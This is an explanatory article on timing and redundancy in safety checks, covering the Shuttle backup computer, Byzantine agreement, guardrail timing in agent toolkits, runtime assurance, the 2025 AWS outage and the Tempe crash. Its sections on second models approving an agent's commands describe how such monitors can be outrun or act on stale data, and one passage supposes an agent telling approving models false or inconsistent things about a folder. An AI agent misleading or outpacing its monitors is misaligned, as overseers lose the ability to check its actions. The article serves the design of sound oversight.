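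The backup reacted to a real irregularity, but if that irregularity posed no danger, this was a false trip. Stopping the countdown was still the right decision, because nobody on the launch pad knew whether the error was harmless, and the analysis took several days. During ascent, the crew would have had a harder choice. The primary could sometimes deviate from its regular timing when it was overloaded, and the backup might then stop listening to it even though the primary was handling the load well. Garman writes that the crew would normally stay with the primary in that case, because they could not switch back to it once the backup had taken over.

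### Did the backup make the Shuttle more reliable?

Garman was sure that the backup helped against an error shared by all four primary computers, but less sure that it made the whole system more reliable. IBM had changed the primary's timing to suit the backup during the last and most difficult stage of development, and the additional program added complexity. People on the project still argued about whether the primary would have become just as reliable if its programmers had worked without a backup, "either as a complicating factor...or a crutch". Garman said that almost everyone working on the primary felt more comfortable with a backup.

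The backup had also lost some of the simplicity that justified it. Chevers reports that the version for the early landing tests had about 12,000 words of code (a word is a unit of computer memory), half of them for flight control, while the version for orbital flights had almost 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for pairing a complex channel with a simple one depends on the simple one being quite likely to have no faults, which is hard to believe of a program this large.

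The backup was not fully independent either. To save money, its testers reused data from tests of the primary. In one test the two systems' results matched very closely, and both were wrong. Chevers writes that the error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but it showed the danger of not analysing the two systems separately.

The best argument for the backup comes from the primary's error reports. NASA had planned to remove the backup after the first test flights, but Humphrey and Price explain that the number of errors found in the primary fell only gradually, even when programmers were changing little, so NASA kept the backup. According to Jenkins, no Shuttle crew ever needed to use it. Its known effects on the flights are therefore one delayed launch and no rescues. This can't settle Garman's question, because the backup was there for an event so rare that NASA would have expected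 many flights without one, whether or not the backup was worth having.

### Joining a system that is already running

The Shuttle's backup joined a system that had been running for more than a day. A channel that restarts after a fault also has to join late, and it needs the state that the other channels have built up. It can copy that state from the primary channel or rebuild it from its own sensors.

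Suppose the driverless vehicle's braking channel restarts while the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second. To avoid reacting to radar noise, the channel needs five readings, 100 ms apart, before it reports an object. For about half a second, or 10 metres, it reports an empty road even if a lorry is ahead. If a comparator were already using its output, the two channels would disagree, which might cause a false trip. If the braking channel instead copied the primary's list of objects, the two would agree at once, but their agreement would provide no evidence that either was right.

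Humphrey and Price describe a partial solution on the Shuttle. After taking over, the backup read the equipment's current condition directly from the equipment, so that its first commands would not overstress or jolt the controls. This works well for facts that a channel can measure at any moment, such as the position of a wing surface, but it cannot recover a fact that exists only in memory, such as whether a cyclist passed behind a parked van two seconds ago.

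### Two correct programs on either side of a limit

Channels that all started correctly can also end up storing different information. In N-version programming, this can happen even when two correct programs read the same data at the same instant. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when programs compare numbers calculated with limited precision, nobody can guarantee that they will reach the same decision.

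For example, a cooling pump might be designed to start when a machine gets hotter than 100 °C and run until the temperature falls below 90 °C. Two programs calculate the temperature from the same sensors, but they use different methods and round differently. Their results therefore differ by 0.2 degrees, which is well within the accuracy the specification allows.

| Reading | Program A calculates | Program A's command | Program B calculates | Program B's command |
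|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 °C | Pump off | 97.2 °C | Pump off |
| 2 | 99.9 °C | Pump off | 100.1 °C | Pump on |
| 3 | 98.0 °C | Pump off | 98.2 °C | Pump on |
| 4 | 95.0 °C | Pump off | 95.2 °C | Pump on |

At the second reading, the two programs' temperatures fall on different sides of the limit. Program B records that cooling has begun, and program A does not. They then give opposite commands, although their temperatures are as close as before and both programs follow the specification. Their commands will match again only if the temperature falls below 90 °C or rises clearly above 100 °C. If program A controls the pump and the machine settles at 95 °C, the commands may never match again.

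A shared clock does not help, because the programs already read the sensors together. Greater precision makes disagreements rarer but does not eliminate them. If the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110 °C, a difference of 0.2 degrees puts the results on different sides of the limit about once in 100 readings, and a difference of 0.002 degrees does so about once in 10,000. Rounding to whole degrees before the comparison would make 99.9 and 100.1 agree, but 100.4 and 100.6 would become 100 and 101. Any rule that turns a number into a yes or no has to change its answer at some point, and two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of that point.

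The AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested had a similar problem when they measured angles in two equivalent ways. Each test was a separate case, so a disagreement affected only one input, but in a program with memory it continues into later inputs.

Comparators cannot easily handle healthy channels that disagree about whether something should be "on" or "off". *Software Fault Tolerance* (Torres-Pomales, 2000) describes voting methods that treat two numbers as equal if they are close enough. Such a method would accept 99.9 and 100.1 as the same temperature, but it could not match "on" with "off" this way because there is no value in between. With a third program, two would outvote one at every reading, and a comparator that disconnects a channel when a disagreement persists would eventually disconnect a healthy one.

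The Shuttle's timer queue solved this same problem. Clock readings of 2:59.999 in one computer and 3:00.001 in another are like the 99.9 and 100.1, and a shared queue entry prevented the split. This kept the four primary computers identical, but they depended on that entry being close to the real time, and this dependence caused the launch delay.

### When a source sends conflicting messages

Channels can also disagree because a faulty source sends them different data. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, illustrates this with a story of generals and traitors and sets two conditions for a solution: all healthy receivers must end up using the same value, and if the source is healthy too, that value must be the one it sent.

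Comparing messages does not solve the problem when there are only three components and one of them may be faulty. For example, a sensor unit might report either "obstacle" or "clear" to channels A and B, which then exchange the reports they received.

| Faulty part | Sensor unit to A | Sensor unit to B | B's report to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel B | Obstacle | Obstacle | Clear |
| Sensor unit | Obstacle | Clear | Clear |

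Channel A receives the same two messages whether channel B or the sensor unit is faulty, so it must make the same decision in both cases. If B is faulty, A must decide on "obstacle", because a healthy sensor unit sent that value. A must therefore also decide on "obstacle" if the sensor unit is faulty. By the same reasoning, B must decide on "clear" whenever the sensor unit sends it "clear", whatever A reports. So when a faulty sensor unit sends "obstacle" to A and "clear" to B, the two channels make different decisions even though both are healthy.

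Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often lead to errors, and refer readers to the rigorous proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Before that paper, engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty computer.

Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. The sensor unit now sends its value to three channels, and each channel passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one channel is faulty, each healthy channel still has two correct copies. If the sensor unit is faulty, all three channels hold the same three values and reach the same result, using an agreed default if there is no majority. In general, tolerating *m* faulty participants takes at least 3*m* + 1 participants in total. The number of messages also grows quickly,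 from 9 with four participants and one possible fault to 156 with seven participants and two possible faults.

Approximate agreement is as hard to reach as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues proved that three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, cannot guarantee that the loyal ones attack within ten minutes of each other. So widening a comparator's tolerance does not fix the problem of a source that sends conflicting values.

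With signed messages, three participants are enough. A digital signature lets a receiver check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. If channel B is faulty, it can withhold the sensor unit's message but cannot forge one that reads "clear". If the sensor unit is faulty and signs contradictory messages, A and B can show them to each other, recognize that the sensor unit is at fault, and use the same default, such as braking.

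Even this solution depends on timing, because a channel needs a time limit and a reasonably accurate clock to detect a missing message. If the limit is too short, the channel treats a slow message as missing.

### AI channels that keep their own memories

Many AI channels can have all of these problems because they store a lot of state. A driverless vehicle's perception software keeps a track for each object, which is a running record of its position and speed. Suppose it starts a track when its confidence in a detection exceeds 0.5, so that confidence plays the role temperature did in the pump example. Two channels detect a distant cyclist, one with a confidence of 0.49 and the other with 0.51, and only the second starts a track. The cyclist then passes behind a parked van. For the next two seconds both cameras show only the van, but the second channel predicts that a cyclist will emerge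 and slows down, while the first drives on.

The comparator also needs a rule for what counts as a disagreement. Torres-Pomales notes that comparing a whole set of results at once produces many more disagreements than comparing its parts. Two lists of 40 objects will rarely match exactly, so a comparator that requires a complete match would trip constantly. One that compares only the objects in the vehicle's path would trip less often, but it might leave out the cyclist in this example until just before a collision.

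Language models keep their state in the context, the text they receive with each request, which usually includes a record of earlier steps. Agents on long tasks often summarize this record to shorten it. For example, the agent that maintains a company's servers and the second model that approves its commands might each keep their own summary. Early in the task, an engineer allows the agent to delete an old database copy, then later withdraws the permission. If both summaries leave out the withdrawal, the deletion goes ahead. If only the agent's summary leaves it out, the approving model correctly blocks the command. If the engineer never withdrew the permission but the approving model's summary leaves it out, that model may block a deletion the engineer still wants.

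Such differences can last, since each new summary is based on the previous one. Using two copies of the same model does not prevent them, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may summarize the same record differently. A comparator would also have trouble spotting an important difference, because two correct summaries can use entirely different words. Torres-Pomales points out that a voter may wrongly report a failure when a problem has several correct answers.

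An approving model that restarts during a repair has the same choice as the Shuttle's backup. Without a record of the previous steps, it may block a harmless command because it cannot tell why the agent needs it. If it accepts the agent's summary, it can start work at once, but any mistake in the summary then affects both channels. Reading the original commands and the servers' own logs would take longer but make the model less dependent on the agent.

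AI channels can also receive conflicting messages. Suppose the agent tells one approving model that a folder contains temporary files and tells another that it contains customer records. If the two models compare what they received, neither can tell whether the agent was inconsistent or the other model misreported the message. A language model may misreport a message without malice, by rephrasing it in a way that changes its meaning. Forwarding the agent's exact text with the agent's signature would rule out misreporting, provided the models could not alter the signed text or sign messages in the agent's name.

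However, a signature shows only who sent a message. If the folder is full of customer records but the agent tells both models that it contains temporary files, the models will still agree, which satisfies the condition that all receivers use the same value. At least one of them has to look in the folder to find out what it contains.

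## What happens when a safety check is slower than the AI it checks?

If an AI system doesn't wait for its safety check, it may carry out a harmful action, and several more, before the check finishes. If it does wait, conditions can change in the meantime, and the check may approve an action that is no longer safe. Both problems come from the order of events, so they can occur even when the check is perfectly accurate.

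### Checking before, during or after an action

A blocking check runs before the action, and the agent waits for the verdict, so the check can prevent the action. A parallel check runs while the agent keeps working, so the agent may finish the action and start others before the verdict arrives. An after-the-fact check starts once the action is complete. It can't prevent the action, but it can examine the result, which a blocking check has to predict.

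Suppose the agent that maintains a company's servers acts every two seconds, and the second model takes five seconds to check an action. If the check runs in parallel, the agent deletes a folder at 0 seconds, creates an empty folder with the same name at 2 seconds, and restarts the program that uses it at 4 seconds. At 5 seconds, after all three actions, the second model returns "block" for the deletion.

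| When the check runs | What the agent has done when the first verdict arrives | Time for 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Nothing | 11 min 40 s |
| Alongside the agent | The first action and two more | 3 min 20 s |
| After the whole task | All 100 actions | 3 min 20 s |

In general, the number of extra actions is the time the check takes divided by the time between actions, rounded down. This assumes that a separate copy of the second model starts checking each action immediately. A single copy would fall further behind with every action. It would finish checking the 20th action after 100 seconds, by which time the agent would have carried out another 30.

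A late verdict is still useful if someone can undo the action, for example by restoring a folder from a copy, but nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read. An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. The restarted program in the example may write to the new folder immediately, so an engineer who restores the old one has to work out what to keep from both. A late false trip may also stop the agent at an arbitrary point in a repair.

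### What agent toolkits do by default

Developers often build agents with a toolkit that controls when checks run. In OpenAI's toolkit, a check on the user's request runs in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that this keeps the delay short, but the agent may already have used its tools (programs it can run, for example to edit a file or cancel an order) by the time the check blocks the request. Developers can change a setting to make the agent wait for the check. They can also add checks that run before or after each use of a particular tool.

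OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding work that may be discarded. This is good advice for text that nobody has read yet, but if the agent has already cancelled a customer's order, discarding its output won't undo the cancellation. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has such effects, and to pause for human approval before sensitive actions.

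In Anthropic's toolkit, developers can write hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set moments, and by default the agent waits for them to finish. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists one moment before a tool runs, when a hook can block it, and others after the tool has succeeded or failed. A hook can also let the agent continue without waiting, but it then cannot block the tool, and Anthropic recommends this only for tasks such as logging. A hook that runs after a tool cannot undo what the tool did, but it can replace the result before the model reads it, which may keep an error from affecting the agent's next steps.

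A toolkit also needs a rule for a check that never returns a result. By default, Anthropic's toolkit waits up to 600 seconds for a hook that runs before a tool, then blocks the tool. If the hook crashes instead, the request goes on to the toolkit's normal permission process, unless the developer has chosen to block it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if a review takes too long or becomes unavailable. In earlier versions of Anthropic's toolkit, a tool could still run if a user interrupted the agent before the hook finished. Newer versions cancel the tool call.

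### Filters on text that the user is already reading

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. A filter needs a reasonable amount of text to judge, so the developer has to decide whether to show users that text before or after the filter checks it.

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, can check text before or after the user sees it. According to NVIDIA, without streaming the toolkit checks the whole answer before showing it to the user. With streaming, the filter checks the answer in chunks of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words (a token is a word or part of one). NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* says that, by default, the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the filter finds a violation, the answer stops, but the user has already received the offending chunk. Developers can instead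 hold each chunk until the filter approves it, so the user never sees blocked text but waits longer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the opposite default in its Bedrock service. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, which holds text until the filter has checked it, and an optional asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and blocks only what comes after a violation. AWS does not offer masking of sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because the user would already have received the text. Microsoft introduced a similar option only for customers it had approved, and warned them that the signal of a violation would arrive late.

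Streaming can make the first text appear much sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests, in which the first text appeared after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. However, when streaming, the toolkit both sent the answer in pieces and sent each piece before checking it. Checking each piece first would probably give a delay between the two, so the test doesn't show how much time users save by reading unchecked text.

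Letting a chunk of unsuitable text through before the answer stops may be tolerable in most conversations, but it works poorly if the filter is meant to protect something like a password, which fits easily into one chunk.

### The gap between a check and its use

A blocking check finishes before the action runs, but its information can still go out of date. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes how today's agents work in turns, reading, thinking and acting before they read again. The world keeps changing while they think and while a second model checks their commands, which is how the server agent's approved deletion destroyed the day's invoices.

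Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A blocking check can make it worse. If the agent reads the folder, thinks for two seconds and then waits five seconds for the second model, it acts on information that is seven seconds old instead of two.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how often agents' tasks leave such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from an existing test environment in which an agent handles banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. They removed tasks that tested a different security problem or needed only one use of a tool, which left 66. In 56 of these, they judged by hand that an early step read information and a later step relied on it being unchanged. The pattern is therefore very common, but the count doesn't measure how often the information actually changes in the gap.

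They then tried three remedies, using the model GPT-4o.

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for pairs of tools that could leave a gap. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the tasks' model solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two tools into one, so that the second runs immediately after the first, shortened the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

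With all three remedies in place, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the difference is only about three runs, too few to be confident about. The shorter gap is the clearest result, but combining tools saves time by removing the model's chance to consider the first result before using the second tool. Combining them therefore suits only steps where a fixed rule can decide.

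Shortening the gap makes a harmful change less likely but not impossible. If other programs change a record at random moments, once a minute on average, the chance of a change within a gap of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60). That is 8% for a gap of five seconds, 2.8% for 1.70 seconds and 0.12% for 0.07 seconds. An agent taking thousands of such steps a day would still sometimes act on stale data.

### Did the record change, or did the reason for the action?

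To close the gap completely, the system has to make a final check as part of the action itself, so that nothing can change between the check and the action. Databases can do this by accepting a change only if a stated condition holds when the change is written. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three such conditions: that nothing in the system has changed since the agent read it, that the particular record has not changed, and that the facts that justified the action are still true.

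In one example, an agent tries to put a saved copy of some data into use because the copy has passed its validation tests.

| What happens before the agent acts | Nothing has changed? | This record has not changed? | The facts still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy fails a later validation test | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone updates the audit information in its record | Block | Block | Allow |
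| Another program writes an unrelated note elsewhere | Block | Allow | Allow |

Zheng and colleagues built harmful and harmless changes like these for 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models and replayed them all against each kind of check. They also ran scripted actions on a real database while a second program made its change just before the action took effect.

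In the scripted tests, 45.5% of actions were unsafe when there was no check. The rate was the same when ordinary application software checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, because every harmful change arrived between the check and the write. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of actions with this separate check were unsafe, so a developer could use it for a long time without noticing the flaw.

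All three conditions prevented every unsafe action of the kinds they were designed for, but they differed in how many safe actions they blocked. When a harmless change left an action safe, requiring that nothing had changed blocked it 100% of the time, requiring an unchanged record blocked it 80% of the time, and checking the facts never blocked it. The 80% reflects the test's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes altered the record concerned. In a real system, the figure would depend on how often people and programs edit records in ways that don't matter to the agent's action.

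Checking the facts has its own weakness, because someone has to list them in advance. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, and all five got past the check. In one, an agent granted access based on an approval that had expired after the agent read it. Requiring an unchanged record prevented this hazard and two others, because those changes altered the record. None of the three conditions caught the remaining two, in which the important change was in a different database table.

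One of those two involved deleting a file that another job had just begun to use. Making the deletion command search for such jobs worked when the new job was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which the database was saving the job at the same time. Making both programs lock the file's record first solved the problem, because one then had to wait for the other. This raised the typical deletion time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

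A record's version number also has to come from a reliable source. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of the replayed actions were unsafe. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, and that number sometimes happened to match the record's new version. When the surrounding software recorded the number, no unsafe action got through.

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other systems, because they come from small models, a mixture of changes that the researchers chose, and a scoring program developed alongside the checks. But the differences between the conditions follow from what each condition compares, so they do not depend on which language model proposes the action.

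### Approvals that go out of date

The gap can be much longer when a person has to approve an action. OpenAI's toolkit pauses the agent until someone decides, and if the decision might take a while, the developer can store the paused task and resume it later. An engineer might approve the deletion of an old database copy in the evening, and the agent might carry it out the next morning. If the main database failed overnight, the agent could be deleting the only good copy left.

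Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this problem with a shorter delay, in which one system granted permission and another carried out the action. In 9.1% of the scripted actions, someone withdrew the permission in between and the action went ahead anyway. They recommend checking permission as part of the action, for instance by having the database verify it when it writes. If an approval took hours, the facts behind it also need to be checked again, since the permission may still be valid after the reasons for it no longer hold.

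After a check blocks an action, the explanation the agent receives strongly affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues gave models various messages about actions that had become unsafe. The models tried the action again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 26.6% of the time when given the current data instead, 5.2% when also told that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when told which condition. The check would have blocked these retries too, but each one takes time and gives a faulty check another chance to let the action through.

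### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An outdated check caused one of the most disruptive AWS failures of recent years. The programs that acted on it were conventional automation, not AI, but they were redundant and ran independently.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two kinds of program kept these addresses up to date. A Planner regularly produced new plans for distributing traffic. Three Enactors carried out the plans, each in a different group of data centres so that the others could continue if one failed.

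1. One Enactor picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan already in use. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying some of the addresses.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
4. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
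5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. Since that plan was now in use, DynamoDB's main address lost all its entries.
6. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

This happened at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had restored the DNS information by 2:25 am, but problems in other services continued until 2:20 pm.

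Having three Enactors was good protection against one of them stopping, but not against one that was slow but still working. The failure also required a second Enactor to overtake the first and delete its plan. It was sensible to check whether a plan was newer than the one in use. If the slow Enactor had repeated that check as part of each update, it would probably have left the new plan in place. The clean-up selected plans by age, but it should have checked whether they were in use.

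Timing also prolonged the recovery. Once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of them. This took so long that attempts expired before finishing, which added more attempts to the queue. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks sometimes failed healthy equipment and then passed it a moment later, so the system repeatedly took working capacity out of service and put it back. Engineers eventually stopped these false trips by switching off part of the automatic response.

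AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add further protection. It also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks.

### When the delay is worth it

Parallel checks make the most sense when a blocking check would delay every user and nothing irreversible can happen before the check finishes. Either arrangement can be cheaper to run. A parallel check wastes computing whenever it blocks a request that the main model has already begun to answer. The company Writer points out that a blocking check is faster for requests it rejects, because the main model never runs.

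Writer also offers a compromise in which the check and the main model start together, but the software holds the answer until the check finishes. If the model needs four seconds and the check needs one, the user waits four seconds instead of the five needed to run them one after the other, and never sees unchecked text. This works well for a chatbot's answer but is harder with an agent, which often can't plan its next step until it has seen the result of the last one.

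Running several checks in parallel also saves time, but only if they don't interfere with one another. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that checks which alter the user's request can produce errors when run this way, because the result depends on which one finishes first. Running checks in parallel also doesn't make those with the same blind spots any less likely to miss the same hazard.

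For agents, it seems sensible to make only irreversible actions wait for a verdict. If five of the server agent's 100 actions are irreversible, the task takes 3 minutes 45 seconds. It would take 3 minutes 20 seconds if all the checks ran in parallel, and 11 minutes 40 seconds if every action waited. During the five seconds that an irreversible action waits, the verdicts on all earlier actions also arrive. The time saved depends on sorting the actions correctly, and a deletion that is reversible today may become irreversible once someone removes the last copy.

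A fast check also has to follow the slow one. A language model can judge whether a deletion is reasonable, but by the time it answers, the information it used is seconds old. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, checking the listed facts during the write typically took 0.19 milliseconds, so adding this check after the model's approval would cause almost no delay.

An AI can wait for a slower check only if the system it controls can stay as it is in the meantime. Waiting five seconds to delete a folder does no harm, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time, and if the AI does nothing, the vehicle keeps driving.

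## Can a backup take over in time?

A backup can take over in time only if it starts while it can still return the system to safety. Detecting a danger, confirming it, switching channels and moving the controls all take time, so the takeover has to begin earlier than if the backup acted instantly. But if it begins too early, the backup will often interrupt a primary channel that would have handled the situation.

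### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. One form of it, the Simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how the system chooses between them in each cycle.

1. The primary channel, which may be an AI or a human pilot, proposes a command.
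2. A monitor predicts what state the system will be in one cycle later if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether this state is in the safe set, which contains states from which the backup can keep the system out of danger indefinitely.
4. If it is, the primary's command goes through unchanged. If not, the system carries out the backup's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, where u is the command that the system carries out:

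u = u_primary if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_backup otherwise.

A system can leave the safe set before anything has visibly gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 mph is two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time.

The monitor lets through only commands that keep the system in the safe set. When it blocks one, the backup takes over, and by definition the backup can keep the system safe from any state in that set. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there whatever the primary channel does, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety argument each time they update the AI. The argument assumes that the sensor data and the prediction are accurate and that the backup acts on time.

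Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes very hard for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it would end in a safe state, such as a car standing still or an aircraft flying in a circle. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but it takes computing time and is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

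### The time budget

Suppose the driverless vehicle is approaching the stationary lorry at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and they then slow it at a constant rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = v t + v²/(2a).

The vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², needs about 33 metres to stop once braking begins. Each 0.1 seconds of delay before braking adds 2 metres. The vehicle is in the safe set only if the lorry is at least this total distance away, so a longer delay makes the set smaller.

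The braking channel in the earlier example reads its radar every 100 milliseconds and signals for braking after two readings in a row under 47 metres. The table adds up the longest possible delays, with invented figures for the switch and the brakes.

| Step | Longest time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first reading under 47 m | 100 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waiting for a second reading to confirm it | 100 ms | 2.0 m |
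| Computing the output | 80 ms | 1.6 m |
| Switching from the primary channel to the backup | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
| Waiting for the brakes to take effect | 200 ms | 4.0 m |
| Braking to a stop | 3.33 s | 33.3 m |
| Total | 3.86 s | 43.9 m |

The vehicle stops with 3.1 metres to spare. With no delays, it could stop within 47 metres from speeds of up to 23.7 metres per second. The delays reduce that limit to 20.8 metres per second.

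The calculation must also include anything the primary channel might do before the backup takes over. If the AI wrongly accelerates at 3 m/s² until the switch is complete, the vehicle needs 47.7 metres to stop and hits the lorry. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, it needs about 77 metres even without that error, so the backup would have to start braking much earlier.

Small delays matter because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. A vehicle that has 2 metres less than it needs to stop will hit the lorry at 4.9 metres per second, or about 18 km/h. Designers therefore add a buffer so that the backup starts before the system reaches the edge of the safe set.

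### Waiting to confirm an alarm

The braking channel could avoid most false trips by waiting for more readings before braking. Suppose random noise makes one reading in 100 look like an obstacle when the road is clear. The table shows how often the channel would brake on a clear road, and how much room it would have left when there really is a lorry ahead.

| Readings in a row needed | Average time between false trips | Result with a real lorry |
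|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | Stops with 5.1 m to spare |
| 2 | 17 minutes | Stops with 3.1 m to spare |
| 3 | 28 hours | Stops with 1.1 m to spare |
| 4 | 117 days | Hits the lorry at 3.3 metres per second |

Each additional reading makes false emergency stops about 100 times rarer, but the vehicle travels another 2 metres before braking. The channel in this example has time for at most three readings, and with three it would still cause one false emergency stop every 28 hours of driving, which is far too many.

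Waiting for more readings also helps less when errors persist. If a metal sign beside the road looks like an obstacle to the radar, it may do so in every reading, and waiting for a fourth will use up the margin without preventing the false trip. A better sensor, or a different kind, would help more.

### What can go wrong during a takeover

A backup may start from outdated information. At 20 metres per second, a position that is 300 milliseconds old is wrong by 6 metres, which is more than the margin in the example. Some designs let the backup follow the last safe path it calculated if it can't find a new one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this allows engineers to use a backup they have not verified, because the system always has a checked path to follow. In traffic, however, that path stays safe only while other road users move as predicted.

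Hobbs and colleagues describe an extra monitor that checks for failed sensors and stale signals and prevents the backup from acting on them. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre, but it leaves the system without a backup until the data is good again.

The two channels can also conflict if both send commands at once. The primary might steer around the lorry while the backup brakes hard. Either action could be safe alone, but the tyres may not have enough grip for both. The vehicle needs a rule for which command has priority.

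Backups can also conflict with one another. A low-flying aircraft might have to avoid both the ground and another aircraft. One experimental design has a separate backup for each danger and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. That makes each backup easier to verify, but escaping one danger may take the aircraft into the other. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, although Hobbs and colleagues report that it takes much more time and money to develop.

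Control can also switch rapidly between the primary channel and the backup, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set and the backup brakes for one cycle. The vehicle slows from 20 to 19.4 metres per second, which brings it back into the safe set. The primary channel regains control and accelerates, and the backup brakes again. This repeated switching wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. It may also leave each channel using state that has been out of date since the last switch.

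Designers can prevent chatter by requiring a larger margin to return control to the primary channel than to take it away. They can also keep the backup in control until it meets a separate condition, such as bringing the vehicle to a stop. Both methods interrupt the primary channel for longer.

Instead of switching, a system can adjust the primary's command only as much as safety requires, or gradually blend the two commands. Hobbs and colleagues say the first method eliminates chatter but needs more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists both chatter and computing time among that method's problems. It describes blending as hard to verify because control passes continuously from one channel to the other. It therefore recommends Simplex for systems that have little computing power and must react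 quickly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had one human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the automated system responded.

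| Time before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

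The SUV was travelling at about 20 metres per second. When the system first detected the woman, she was about 107 metres away, more than twice the distance the SUV needed to stop. But each time the system changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

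Uber's system recognized an emergency only when the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The SUV covered about 19 of the 22 metres in that second, and the operator got no alert that the system was delaying braking.

Even braking at full capacity with no delay, the SUV would have needed about 21 metres to stop. The suppression therefore removed a chance to reduce the force of the impact, but most of the time available to prevent it had already passed.

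Uber's limits on braking made the problem worse. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. That delay adds about 13 metres to a stop from 20 metres per second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

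The SUV also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake controller had no rule for choosing between the systems if both sent a braking command.

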